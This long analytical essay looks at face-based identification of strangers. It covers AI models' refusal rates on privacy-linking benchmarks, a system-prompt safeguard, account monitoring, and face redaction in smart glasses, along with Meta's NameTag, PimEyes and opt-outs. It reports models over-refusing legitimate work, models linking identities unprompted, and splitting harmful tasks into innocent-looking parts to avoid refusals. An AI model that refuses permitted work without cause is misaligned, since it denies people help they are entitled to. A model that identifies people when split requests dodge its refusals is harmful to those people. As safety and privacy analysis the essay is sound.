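*MultiPriv*, the November 2025 benchmark in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused so often, provides the broadest published set of refusal rates for this kind of task. It uses 40 invented people, each with a written profile and ten images, such as a portrait or a medical report. The models had to connect these pieces, for example to match a name to a separate picture of a face, or to work out where the patient in a medical report lived. For the address, a model could find the patient's name on the report and then the matching address on a vehicle licence.

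| Model | Refused | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 84% | 85% |

OpenAI's models were at least as good as the others at linking pieces of information, and their low overall scores came mostly from refusals. The search tests in the previous section would have counted these refusals as errors, but MultiPriv treats them as effective protection.

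GPT-5 refused more often when it reasoned longer. It refused 30% of questions at the lowest reasoning setting, 50% at the medium setting and 68% at the highest. (The table lists 45% for what seems to be the same medium setting, so these averages are approximate.) At the medium setting, it refused 43% of questions in English and 56% in Chinese. A rule that protects a person should not depend on the language of the question, so GPT-5 was probably not applying one clear rule.

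These figures don't measure the share of real strangers that each model would decline to name. The people were invented, the models had no search tools, and all the documents came with the question. The companies have since released newer models.

Training can produce much higher refusal rates when the forbidden request is narrow. In 2024, GPT-4o refused to identify speakers by their voices in 98% of test cases where it should have, up from 83% in an early version, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. It is harder to train a model to refuse to identify people from photographs, because an attempt can begin with almost any question about a picture.

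### Four ways to use a model

Whether a refusal matters depends heavily on how the user has set up the chain.

| Case | What the model receives | Which rules apply | Whether a refusal ends the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user uploads a photograph to an assistant | The photograph and the question | The usage policy, training and the app's system prompt | Yes within the assistant, but the user can still go to a face search engine |
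| An assistant's agent has image search | The photograph, the question and the search results | The same, if they cover names that a tool finds | Yes, if it comes before the user sees a name |
| A program sends a company's model text from search results | Text and names, but no face | The usage policy and training; rules about faces have nothing to act on | Only until the program's owner changes models or reads the pages |
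| An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer | Whatever the user supplies | The law and any licence terms, with no company watching | No, because the user can modify or replace the model |

In the first case, an assistant without search tools could probably only have guessed at an ordinary person's name, so the refusal was less decisive than it looks. It is still useful because it prevents a confident wrong answer.

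Critics can argue that refusals cannot control the chain, because a face search engine matches the face and the model never has to recognise anybody. The work left for the model looks like ordinary reading and comparison, and if one model refuses it, the user can switch to another.

### The face search engine matches the face

This premise is true of I-XRAY and of many agents, since an image search tool may supply the name. But an agent usually sees the whole task, so it has enough information to recognise that it is identifying someone.

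That reply works best for an agent that a company runs. It also applies to an assistant that receives an uploaded photograph, though an assistant without search tools performs fewer steps that a refusal could stop. It fails for the text-only program because the model never receives the photograph. An open-weight agent may receive as much information as a company's agent, but its user can remove any tendency to refuse.

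A model that can see the whole task can refuse it, but it may not. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of ten-record tables, one about known people and one about anonymous people. Exactly one person appeared in both. In one version, the user asked a harmless question that needed both tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second, the user asked the model to find anyone who appeared in both tables. In the third, the user gave a customer number and asked for that person's anonymous record.

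Claude 4.5 never refused the third request, although nothing about it was hidden. GPT-5 refused it 25% of the time when the data were tables of places and times, and 5% of the time for each of the other two types of data. Ko and colleagues suspect that a named target combined with locations looks more like tracking, which safety training discourages more strongly.

These were data tables about invented people, so the rates may not carry over to photographs. An agent might well refuse more often when given a picture of a stranger. Still, a company can't assume that its agent will refuse just because the agent can tell what it is doing.

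### The model's part looks ordinary

When a program sends only text, a request to find the name that five pages have in common could come from a sales department. Li (2026) points out in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that a model cannot verify a user's intent, and that harmful tasks are harder to refuse when they are split into innocent parts.

Models may identify people even when nobody asks them to. Given the harmless question about reviews and spending, and similar ones, Claude 4.5 picked out the person who appeared in both tables in 77% of cases, o4-mini (another OpenAI model) in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. Ko and colleagues observed no refusals of these requests, which contained little that a model would have reason to refuse.

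A company could tell its model to guess what the user intends, but bad guesses can make the model's answers worse. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* describes an experiment with a small Qwen model and requests that combined a picture with text. The researchers added notes about the user's intent, some of which assumed motives that nothing in the picture or text supported. With these notes, the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. When the notes kept to the visible evidence and left uncertain motives open, 12.1% of answers opened with a refusal and 41.7% were both safe and helpful. The requests weren't specifically about faces, but the experiment suggests that rules should rely on evidence in the conversation, not speculation about motive.

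Unlike the model, the company can look at many requests from the same account. One request to reconcile five web pages means little, but eight hundred in a day, each about a different private person and followed by a search for a home address, would be much more suspicious. OpenAI monitors use of its services and may cut off customers who break its rules. Services must also get its approval before giving others direct access to its models, which should make it harder for one customer's requests to go unnoticed among everyone else's.

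Account monitoring can help in the first three cases, including the text-only program, where the model itself has almost no information on which to base a refusal. It can't help with an open-weight model on a private computer, because no company receives the requests.

It also works poorly when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 accounts in a million run identification chains, and an automatic check flags 90% of them along with 1% of the innocent accounts. The check would flag

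100 × 0.9 = 90 guilty accounts

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 innocent ones

so fewer than one flagged account in a hundred would be guilty. If the check wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent accounts, about 8% of the flagged ones would be guilty. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company would need people to review the flagged accounts before closing any. Those reviewers might have to read customers' private conversations, which has a privacy cost too.

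Monitoring also misses people who want to identify just one stranger. A stalker may make a single request from a normal-looking account, which leaves no pattern to detect.

### An instruction not to link people

Ko and colleagues also tested a safeguard, a system prompt that instructed the models not to connect the anonymous records with known people, to refuse requests to find a specific individual, and to offer statistics about groups instead. The table shows how often each model found the right person and gives a usefulness score from 0 to 1, which measures whether the model completed the intended task.

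| Request | Model | Person found | Person found, with safeguard | Usefulness | Usefulness, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Harmless question | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Harmless question | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Named target | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Named target | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
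| Named target | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The safeguard worked very well on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and somewhat less well on o4-mini. This is strong evidence that the high rates without it were not inevitable, since the models could follow a rule against linking people once they were given one.

The loss in usefulness varied a lot. The models lost 0.05 to 0.10 on the harmless question, which is the clearest loss because the user hadn't asked for anyone's identity. Claude 4.5 lost more than half of its usefulness with a named target. Ko and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, which also stopped it from doing legitimate work with the two tables. GPT-5 lost only 0.05 under the same instructions, so most of Claude's loss was probably avoidable.

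The models were told that one source was anonymous and that they must not identify anyone in it, which helped the safeguard. In an identification chain, the web pages from a face search carry no such label.

Who writes the system prompt matters even more. An AI company can put an instruction like this into its own assistant or agent. When someone else's program calls the model, that program's owner writes the prompt, and a person building a chain of tools to identify strangers has no reason to include the instruction. To cover those programs, the company would have to train the rule into the model or enforce it with separate checks.

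### Users can replace the model

Refusal rates in *MultiPriv* ranged from 45% for GPT-5 to zero for Llama 4, and the permissive models answered almost as accurately as the stricter ones. One model's refusal therefore doesn't protect a stranger if the user can switch to a more permissive model that can do the job. Reading captions and comparing names is not very demanding, so many models can probably do it.

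Replacing a model still takes some effort, which may put off casual users. A person who idly asks an assistant about somebody on a train may give up after one refusal. They might not know that face search engines exist, or might not want to pay for one. The refusal could also make them question whether they should ask.

Li's experiments suggest that identifying someone takes little effort when an assistant doesn't refuse. She tried to find the publications that scientists had described in the interviews Anthropic released without names, and found the right ones for six of the 24 interviews she tested. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Ordinary chat services with web search were similarly successful, so a user didn't need to write a program. These results show that a determined person can easily replace one tool with another, but also that a refusal may be the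 main obstacle for a casual user.

How much a refusal hinders someone depends on how many people they want to identify. Suppose that reading face search results by hand takes ten minutes per person. A refusal would delay a stalker with one target by only ten minutes. Somebody who wanted to name a thousand people at a demonstration would need about 167 hours, so they would have a strong reason to automate the reading. They would also be more likely to write a program, choose a model that doesn't refuse and keep using it.

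Friction therefore protects people best from idle curiosity in the first two cases, where the user relies on a finished product. It does little against the text-only program, because its owner can already code and may be able to switch models in minutes. With an open-weight model, the friction comes at the start, when the user has to find suitable hardware and get the software working. After that, each identification takes little effort, and no company can refuse it.

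### People who need help with faces

Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask who is in front of them. A blind person who walks into a meeting may not know which colleagues are there until they speak. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see a face but have trouble telling whose it is, and may walk past a friend in an unexpected place. A person with dementia may no longer recognise a grandchild or a regular carer.

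Most of these people want to recognise someone they already know. Sighted commuters can't name the strangers on a platform either, so a rule that keeps strangers anonymous doesn't put blind commuters at a disadvantage.

Sighted people can recognise many public figures, however. If an assistant declines to name the prime minister in a newspaper photograph, it withholds from a blind reader what sighted readers can see at a glance, and it protects very little privacy. GPT-5 did refuse some requests for facts about public figures in the TOOLSMITH tests. A company could make an exception for well-known people, but it would have to decide whether that includes a village councillor or somebody who once appeared in a viral video.

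Names visible in the picture are an easier case. An assistant can read a name badge or caption aloud without recognising a face, and a sighted person could read it too. A ban on naming anyone in an image would block this for almost no benefit, at least when the user only wants the text read.

The case for teachers is weaker. A camera that supplied names would be convenient for a teacher with 150 new pupils, but schools often have class lists with photographs that the teacher can learn from instead. Children also can't easily object to a teacher's camera.

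Journalists sometimes need to confirm who is in a picture and sometimes need to identify a stranger. Checking whether a picture shows the politician named in its caption requires comparing it with known photographs of that one person. An assistant can help by comparing the surroundings, finding earlier copies or pointing out signs of editing. Naming an unknown soldier filmed committing a crime means searching for a stranger, and waiting for his consent would defeat the purpose. Such a search can serve the public, but anyone can claim to be a journalist, and the model can't verify that.

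The company can, at least in principle, check users' claims. OpenAI already grants some partners exceptions to its usage policies after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. It could treat an established newsroom the same way. This would leave out many freelancers and amateur investigators, including some very good ones, but the model would not have to guess who is telling the truth.

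### Consent and a gallery of acquaintances

Most people who need help with faces want to recognise family, friends or colleagues, so a company could let its assistant name people from a gallery the user has built, but have it decline to name anyone identified through a web search. The company can enforce this rule more reliably than one about the user's purpose, because its software can record which tool supplied a name, but nobody can check why the user wanted it.

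A small gallery also makes far fewer mistakes. With 150 people in it and a false match rate of one in a million, the expected number of false matches for each stranger the user meets is

150 × 0.000001 = 0.00015

or about one for every 6,700 strangers, against about a thousand for every search of a billion faces. The designer could even accept a false match rate of one in 100,000, so that the software missed fewer friends, and it would still mislabel only about one stranger in 670. For a person with dementia, a stricter threshold would be wiser, because software that mistook a stranger at the door for their son could put them in danger.

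Requiring consent would further protect the people in a blind person's gallery. OpenAI bans face recognition databases made without consent, so a gallery whose members have agreed could be allowed. Without some check, a user could save a stranger's photograph and label the stranger an acquaintance. The product could require each person to confirm from their own phone before it stored their face. This would be a small burden for most relatives and colleagues, and a stranger would be unlikely to confirm.

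Bystanders are harder to deal with because the software has to compute an embedding of a passer-by's face, without their consent, to find out whether they are in the gallery. Deleting the embedding immediately after the comparison would keep the harm small, but a person who objects to any processing of their face would have no way to opt out. Whether the law requires their consent is a separate question from whether the user learns their name.

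Limiting recognition to a gallery of the wearer's acquaintances also does not protect those acquaintances from the wearer. An abusive former partner already has the victim's name and probably dozens of photographs, and may have obtained consent during the relationship. Glasses that recognised the victim in a crowd could help the abuser find the victim again after a move. The victim would need a way to withdraw consent without contacting the abuser, and the withdrawal would have to delete the entry from a device that the abuser controls.

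## What the makers of smart glasses control

A company that makes camera glasses could limit their face recognition to acquaintances who have agreed to be recognised. It decides what the camera's software does, when a warning light comes on and which other companies' apps receive the video. It has much less control once the wearer saves a photograph, because the wearer can then upload it to PimEyes from any phone or computer.

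Meta played down its part in the Harvard demonstration, replying that the students' software would have worked with pictures from any camera and that its glasses have a light to warn people nearby. An information sheet for staff at the retailer Sunglass Hut says that Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses "do not have facial recognition technology".

### Would any camera do?

Meta's argument is right about the technology, because people can identify strangers without camera glasses. PimEyes accepts photographs from any source, and Acquisti and his colleagues ran a similar chain from a phone in 2011.

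But a phone gives the stranger some warning. "If you're holding up your phone to somebody's face, they're going to know," the lawyer Gene Kang says in Hong's *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (2026). Someone who knows can object or turn away. Kang adds that a person who sees the phone and does nothing has arguably consented, which is much harder to argue about someone filmed with glasses.

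Glasses also get a better picture than a phone used to film secretly at waist height. People in conversation usually look at each other, so a camera beside the wearer's eye films the other person from the front, the best angle for face recognition. Nguyen got this view of Hoda just by asking for directions.

The biggest difference may come from cameras that stay on. For now, wearers of Meta's glasses have to press a button or speak a command to take a picture. But Meta is testing a "super-sensing" prototype that would record sound continuously and take a photograph every few seconds, according to a Financial Times report described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*. The wearer could later ask about what they had seen or heard. At one picture every five seconds, eight hours of wear would produce 5,760 pictures. Unlike someone with a phone,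 who has to choose whom to photograph, the wearer would photograph almost everyone they faced. Three US senators raised a similar worry about face recognition in a letter to Meta, writing that a wearer passes "hundreds, if not thousands, of people" a day, who have no practical way to consent (*Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, Senator Merkley's office).

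Some evidence links hidden cameras to harassment. Researchers at the University of Sydney analysed more than 350 "pick-up artist" videos, in which men film themselves approaching women in public. They classed the behaviour in 60% as potentially harassing and found a relationship between its severity and how covert the camera appeared to be, Hong reports. The researchers chose a genre built on such approaches, so the 60% can't be applied to people who wear camera glasses in general. Men who intend to harass women may also choose hidden cameras, which would produce the relationship without the camera causing the behaviour.

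Meta's two replies are also hard to reconcile. Strangers can usually tell they may be filmed when someone raises a phone, so phones don't need a warning light. By putting a light on its glasses, Meta accepted that the glasses needed another way to warn people.

### Whether people notice the light

Meta's glasses have had a recording light since the first model in 2021. The light has to warn strangers, who may never have seen such glasses and have a few seconds to work out what it means. Meta defends the light by pointing to laptop cameras and older video equipment, according to PPC Land, but the laptop is a poor comparison because its light warns the person in front of the screen, who usually owns the machine.

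Hoda didn't publish a good measurement of how many bystanders notice the light, and nobody else seems to have either. Virtual Reality News reports a claim by the Cognitive Privacy Project that most people miss the light or mistake it for a Bluetooth indicator, but it is unclear how the group reached that conclusion. In a 2025 study described in eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain*, purely visual signals got low ratings for their usefulness to distracted or visually limited bystanders, and participants generally preferred signals that reach more than one sense. The research included a focus group of only eight people, so it is better evidence of how a light can fail than of how often lights fail.

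A sound would reach people looking elsewhere, but Meta argues that a shutter noise loud enough for them to hear would be impractical on glasses. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that bystanders in Google's own research said a sign of recording would help them most. That is a good reason to include a signal, but not necessarily a small light.

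Some bystanders use their phones to detect smart glasses instead. Yves Jeanrenaud, a professor, wrote a free app called Nearby Glasses that alerts people when Meta's glasses are close by. It has over 100,000 downloads. Jeanrenaud calls the app imperfect, and the glasses it detects may not be recording.

Even a stranger who sees the light and understands it learns only that the camera is on. The light looks the same whether the wearer is filming a street musician or collecting faces to search for.

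### Tampering with the light

By 2026, people were selling services to disable the light on Meta's glasses. Meta's terms already forbade wearers from tampering with it, as Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* notes, and the glasses already disabled the camera if they detected something covering the light. In July 2026, Meta announced an update that also shuts off the camera when the glasses detect damage to the light or tampering with it. Meta also removes Facebook Marketplace listings for such services and threatens the sellers with legal action.

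Another update in August extended the check for a covered light to recordings already in progress, according to Outlook Business. At the same time, Meta launched a campaign to explain the light to the public, which suggests the company doesn't expect everyone to understand it.

Capelouto (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*, that Meta had disabled photo and video capture for thousands of users. Meta estimated that people had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses it had sold. According to Komando's *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (2026), it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025 alone, and one in a thousand of those would be about 7,000 pairs.

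The estimate is Meta's own, and it presumably leaves out any tampering that the software can't detect. A small share of wearers can also do a lot of harm, since one person who makes harassing videos may film hundreds of women. Juston Payne, who leads Google's work on glasses, says in Engadget's *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy* that "there will always be ways around what we build."

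The camera can run without the light even if the wearer hasn't tampered with the glasses. On Google's glasses, the light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, but the Gemini assistant can analyse the surroundings without it, according to Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*. Meta executives have discussed leaving the light off while the super-sensing features run, though the plan could change. Meta wouldn't store the raw footage under that plan, but bystanders may still need a warning, because software can compute an embedding from a picture and delete the picture a moment later.

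### Who receives the video

Google's glasses are supposed to hide people's faces when the camera is on but the light is off. Google developed them with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Financial Express' *Samsung Intelligent Eyewear glasses launching in December* gives their release date as 10 December 2026, at first only in the United States and South Korea.

If the wearer asks Gemini about the scene, the glasses send the video to the phone, which sends it to Google's servers. Payne told Tom's Guide that the system redacts faces before the video reaches the Gemini app on the phone (*I asked Google how they're going to overcome the 'pervert glasses' backlash*, 2026). Redacting faces requires detecting them, but not recognizing whose they are.

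If redaction works as designed, Gemini never receives a bystander's face, so neither it nor any search tool connected to it can match one. This is a stronger safeguard than a refusal because users can't get around it by rewording the question. Gemini can presumably still read a name badge, because it has to read menus and street signs. Redaction also disadvantages blind wearers, who couldn't ask Gemini which colleague had just walked in. Help Net Security treats redaction as a design intention and advises organisations to test it before they allow the glasses near sensitive material.

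Photos and videos that the wearer saves still show every face. Companies would probably struggle to change this, since people buy camera glasses partly to photograph their friends. Redaction can therefore stop someone from identifying a stranger through Gemini during a conversation, but not from uploading a saved picture to a face search engine later.

Meta's handling of images has drawn more criticism. Contractors may review pictures that wearers share with its assistant, and a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that workers in Kenya saw people changing clothes and having sex. Google says that human raters can't look at the images its glasses send to Gemini.

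In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta when its employees and contractors can see such images. They also asked whether the glasses blur faces and licence plates in some exchanges with the assistant, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026). They requested answers by 26 November.

### Rules for other companies' apps

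Meta also offers a toolkit that lets developers send video from the glasses to their own phone apps. According to UploadVR, an app can then pass the pictures to another company's AI model. VisionClaw similarly sent pictures from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Gemini.

The video is limited to a resolution of 720p, or 1,280 by 720 pixels. UploadVR attributes this to the Bluetooth connection, not to privacy, but it affects how far away a face can be. Suppose that the shorter side of the frame covers 1.5 metres of the scene at the point where a stranger is standing. A face 15 centimetres wide would then cover

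720 × 0.15 / 1.5 = 72 pixels

which is below the 112 to 256 pixels that face recognition programs typically use. At twice the distance, it would cover 36. A program might still find the right person, but the risk of a miss or a false match would grow. A maker could deliberately give apps a coarser picture, though they would then be worse at reading signs.

Meta's *Wearables Developer Acceptable Use Policy*, updated on 22 September 2026, forbids developers to use the glasses' sensors to identify people by their faces or voices. Meta can approve exceptions, including for accessibility apps. The policy also bans apps that hide the recording light or analyse people nearby to help the user make unwanted approaches. It applies even if the developer never publishes the app.

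Meta's *Wearables Developer Terms*, issued in October 2025, require developers to get Meta's approval before an app's general release. The terms also let Meta monitor the app afterwards and, in some circumstances, audit the developer. Developers may not use data from the glasses for surveillance, defined as gathering information for police, national security or intelligence purposes.

A version of I-XRAY built with this toolkit would clearly break the rules, but Meta would have to find out. Meta's reviewers should catch an app that openly offers to name strangers, but they are much less likely to catch one that a programmer writes for personal use and never submits, particularly if the matching happens on the programmer's own server. The Harvard students didn't need a toolkit because they took their pictures from an Instagram broadcast.

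Google is stricter about live broadcasts. Its app store, Google Play, bans apps that use the glasses' camera for social live-streaming or for identifying faces in real time. Google can also disable the glasses of anyone who breaks its terms, which forbid recording people without permission.

It is less clear how Google would enforce the ban on face recognition. Biometric Update found that Google's documentation describes no control in the operating system that would stop an app with camera access from identifying people. The documentation also does not establish that face redaction applies to other companies' apps, or explain how Google would police apps from outside its store. Google could redact faces in the video sent to every app except those it has approved. Apps with harmless uses for faces would have to wait for approval, but bystanders' protection would depend less on every developer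 obeying the ban.

| | Meta's glasses | Google and Samsung's glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Blinks when the camera captures photos or video | Comes on for photos and video that the wearer saves |
| Faces shown to the assistant | Senators have asked whether Meta blurs them | Google designed the system to redact them |
| Face recognition by other companies' apps | Meta bans it but can approve exceptions | Google bans it |
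| Live broadcasts on social media | Meta offers them on Facebook and Instagram | Google Play bans apps that offer them |

### Companies that held face recognition back

A maker can also decide whether to build in face recognition. Google banned face recognition apps from Google Glass in 2013. Facebook, now Meta, discussed adding the feature to glasses in 2021 but decided against it, according to Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers quiz Meta over ‘dangerous’ facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. BuzzFeed News had reported that February that the company was considering it, according to the copy of the senators' letter from Senator Markey's office (2026).

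Later in 2021, Facebook shut down the system that suggested names for people in users' photos. It promised to delete more than a billion face templates, citing public concern and the lack of clear rules. The company had faced a lawsuit over photo tagging since 2015. The journalist Kashmir Hill noted that Google and Facebook were reluctant to release face recognition products after that lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Meta trims smart glasses privacy policy ahead of possible FRT integration*.

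Clearview AI's contract with the US Air Force suggests that the technology was available by 2022, so Google and Facebook had made a choice they could reverse.

### Meta's NameTag

On 13 February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to put face recognition into its glasses as early as that year. Four people involved in the plans described a feature called Name Tag, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's assistant. An internal document acknowledged "safety and privacy risks", according to Android Authority. One proposal was to introduce the feature at a conference for blind people. A memo suggested launching it in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other things.

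It was unclear whether the feature would name only a wearer's contacts on Facebook and Instagram or also strangers who had posted photos there. The senators asked Meta about both possibilities in their first letter, in March.

On 4 June, WIRED reported that the phone app for Meta's glasses, which had more than 50 million downloads, already contained the software. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta had added the main components as early as January, before the Times report. Publicly, the company still said it was "thinking through" face recognition. By May, the app called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

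Buchodi's test of the dormant software, published on the same day, was part of a wider analysis of the app. The analysis found three models totaling about 100 megabytes. One detects faces, another crops and straightens them, and the largest, at 96 megabytes, computes the embeddings. The app also had a database with fields for people's names, an index for comparing faces, and a notification that reported a match. These are stronger evidence than the models, which Buchodi points out don't prove much by themselves because plenty of apps detect faces to focus a camera.

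The test photograph was a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. The index contained one face, and the phone displayed "Recognized Michel Foucault". A test with one indexed face can show that the parts work together, but not how accurately they would tell thousands of people apart.

When the index was empty, the software saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called "NameTagsPending", and the files survived a restart. If Meta had activated this for users, a wearer's phone could have stored strangers' faces and put names to them later. Storage space would have been little obstacle, since each embedding takes up 8,192 bytes and a thousand strangers a day would use about 8 megabytes, plus the pictures.

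The analysis could not show that the feature was active for ordinary users. The feature's screens didn't appear on a normal account, and the page the notification was supposed to open was missing. The database belonged to a system built to receive data remotely. WIRED's reporters also found that it was set up to receive updates from Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026). But Buchodi never saw Meta send it any names or faces.

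A Meta spokesman, Ryan Daniels, called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said Meta had released nothing to consumers and had made no final decision. The company said it was "not building a central face database". That statement is compatible with a gallery on each phone, but it doesn't specify who would choose the faces in it.

Meta removed most of the components the next day and did not say whether it had already planned to. It had also licensed face recognition software from the company ROC for internal work on glasses, and the app contained traces of that software too. The licence allowed up to 10 million face templates. That is far more people than anyone knows, but it may have been the size of licence that ROC offered.

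On 13 August, the US patent office published an application from Meta for a camera that could recognise the wearer's wife at a dinner party and centre the picture on her. Biometric Update traces the application to a 2019 filing, so it is weak evidence of what Meta plans now. The application also describes settings that would let people stop others from searching for their identity.

### A gallery on the phone or the open web

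NameTag compared faces with a gallery on the phone, while I-XRAY searched the open web. That difference affects who can be named and who can stop it, as does who adds faces to the gallery.

| | Gallery the wearer fills | Gallery the company fills | Search of the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be named | People whose pictures the wearer has added | Anyone the company includes | Anyone with a usable photograph on an indexed page |
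| Who consents | The product could ask each person to agree | The company could ask its account holders | Usually nobody, though people can ask an engine to remove them |
| Who can switch it off | The wearer or the company | The company | The search engine's operator |

Keeping the gallery on the phone doesn't limit it to people the wearer knows. At 8,192 bytes per face, 500 friends would take up about 4 megabytes and a million strangers about 8 gigabytes, which many phones could hold. With a false match rate of one in a million, each search of a million faces would produce one false match on average. A wearer who saw only the notification couldn't easily tell whether the name came from a short list of friends or a long list of strangers.

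The company could ask its account holders before adding them to such a gallery, and leave out anyone who didn't reply. If it included people by default, many would never learn they were in it. People without accounts would be harder to ask, but they might still appear in a friend's photograph, as happened to the volunteer in Acquisti's experiment who had trusted his privacy settings.

A maker of smart glasses can quickly withdraw its own face recognition, as Meta did when it removed most of NameTag from its app in a day, but it can't switch off an outside service such as PimEyes. If Meta stopped apps from receiving video and ended live broadcasts from its glasses, I-XRAY would lose its live feed, but the wearer could still save a photograph and search with it later.

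## Controls on face search engines and data brokers, and the law

PimEyes's terms already forbade what the Harvard students did. In a letter to the company's owner, Gobronidze, the US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) quotes its rule that "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited". In 2022, Gobronidze described a looser rule that also let users search for people who had consented, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on 'ethical use' of facial recognition search site*.

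### PimEyes's rule before and after a search

PimEyes users only have to tick a few boxes to accept the terms before a search. In October 2023, the site handled about 118,000 searches a day and had no technical way to ensure that people searched only for themselves, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*.

PimEyes announced at the time that it had banned searches for children, which presumably means it estimates age from the uploaded picture. It could enforce its main rule by asking for a live selfie and comparing it with the upload. This is the same kind of one-to-one comparison that unlocks a phone, and it would stop most searches for strangers.

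PimEyes would also lose customers if people could search only for their own face. It advertises to private investigators, who mostly search for other people. Its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, lists a top plan with 500 alerts, which tell a subscriber when new pictures of a face appear online. Somebody watching for their own face needs only a few. Blackburn warns that a stalker could use an alert to follow a victim. She also notes that PimEyes requires proof of identity from people who ask to be removed from its results, but not from people who search.

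A consent rule makes little sense for a tool that identifies people. The lookup service ClarityCheck requires users to have permission from the people in the pictures they upload. The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler, who found nine million of its image files on an unsecured server, pointed out that users trying to identify someone may not have that permission, according to PetaPixel's *Nine Million Photos of People's Faces Discovered in Exposed Database* (2026). Some of the people pictured may not have known that the service held their picture. ClarityCheck denies that it exposed the files publicly, arguing that viewing them required an unlisted web address. But that address was in its website's code, according to Clubic's *9 millions de photos exposées*.

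PimEyes can close an account after a search, but the user still has any name the search revealed. Biometric Update reported that PimEyes had banned two accounts linked to the Harvard students and was investigating six more. The students had drawn attention to themselves with a viral video, which a stalker has no reason to do.

PimEyes has also claimed to block its service in Illinois, which has a strict biometric privacy law. In April 2023, prosecutors there opened the site on a local computer and phone and successfully searched for four residents, three of them local public figures. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) concluded that this might break the state's law.

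Institutions can more easily enforce a ban on face search engines within their own networks. New Zealand's police blocked PimEyes in May 2023, and an audit found that staff had visited the site almost 400 times that year before the block. The police said too little data was transferred during the visits for staff to have made significant use of the site. But an employer's block doesn't stop staff from using such sites on their private phones.

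PimEyes also directs people to the websites that publish their pictures, and offers tools for sending those sites removal requests. This is sensible, because taking down the page removes the caption as well as the picture. But it puts too much responsibility on publishers. A wedding photographer who posts an album may expect the guests and some future customers to look at it, and PimEyes, not the photographer, makes a guest in the background findable by face.

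### Opting out of a face search engine

To opt out of PimEyes, a person submits a photograph of their face, a copy of an identity document and an email address. The Cook County prosecutors found that PimEyes told people in its instructions to leave their name visible on the document, but encouraged them in its privacy policy to hide everything except the face. The prosecutors advised people to hide the name, because showing it would confirm their identity to a foreign company.

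Removal from PimEyes may not last. In 2022, Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, found explicit photographs of herself on the site that she hadn't known were online. She bought its most expensive plan, at $299.99 a month, to hide them. PimEyes later refunded her and emailed her that it had removed the potential results containing her face. About a month later, journalists found that the images were still coming up, according to TRT World.

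TRT World explains that opting out removed only the images PimEyes had already indexed, so people had to keep applying. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog compared this to whack-a-mole.

A face search engine could do better by keeping an embedding of everyone who opts out and hiding any new picture that matches it. It would then have to store the faces of the people who least want it to. It would also need a similarity threshold, so it would miss some of the person's photographs or hide other people's. Suppose that the engine hides each photograph of a person with 95% reliability and the errors are independent. If there are 20 photographs of them online, the chance that at least one still appears is

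1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A person must also send a separate removal request to each engine. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* page, for example, links to its own removal form. Silverman found that some of the nine services he examined wouldn't disclose their owners and that one was based in Iran, so a person may not know who is receiving their face and identity document.

Nguyen and Ardayfio instead removed their details from data broker sites that would reveal their home addresses but left their faces searchable, The Star reports. A stranger could still learn their names from a face search, but would find it harder to locate their homes. This is probably the more realistic option for someone whose work requires a public portrait.

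### California's deletion system for data brokers

Removing an address used to mean writing to every data broker separately. *California's Privacy Delete Button*, by the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026), reports that journalists found 35 brokers had added code to hide their deletion pages from Google's results. In January 2026, California opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends a resident's single deletion request to every broker registered with the state.

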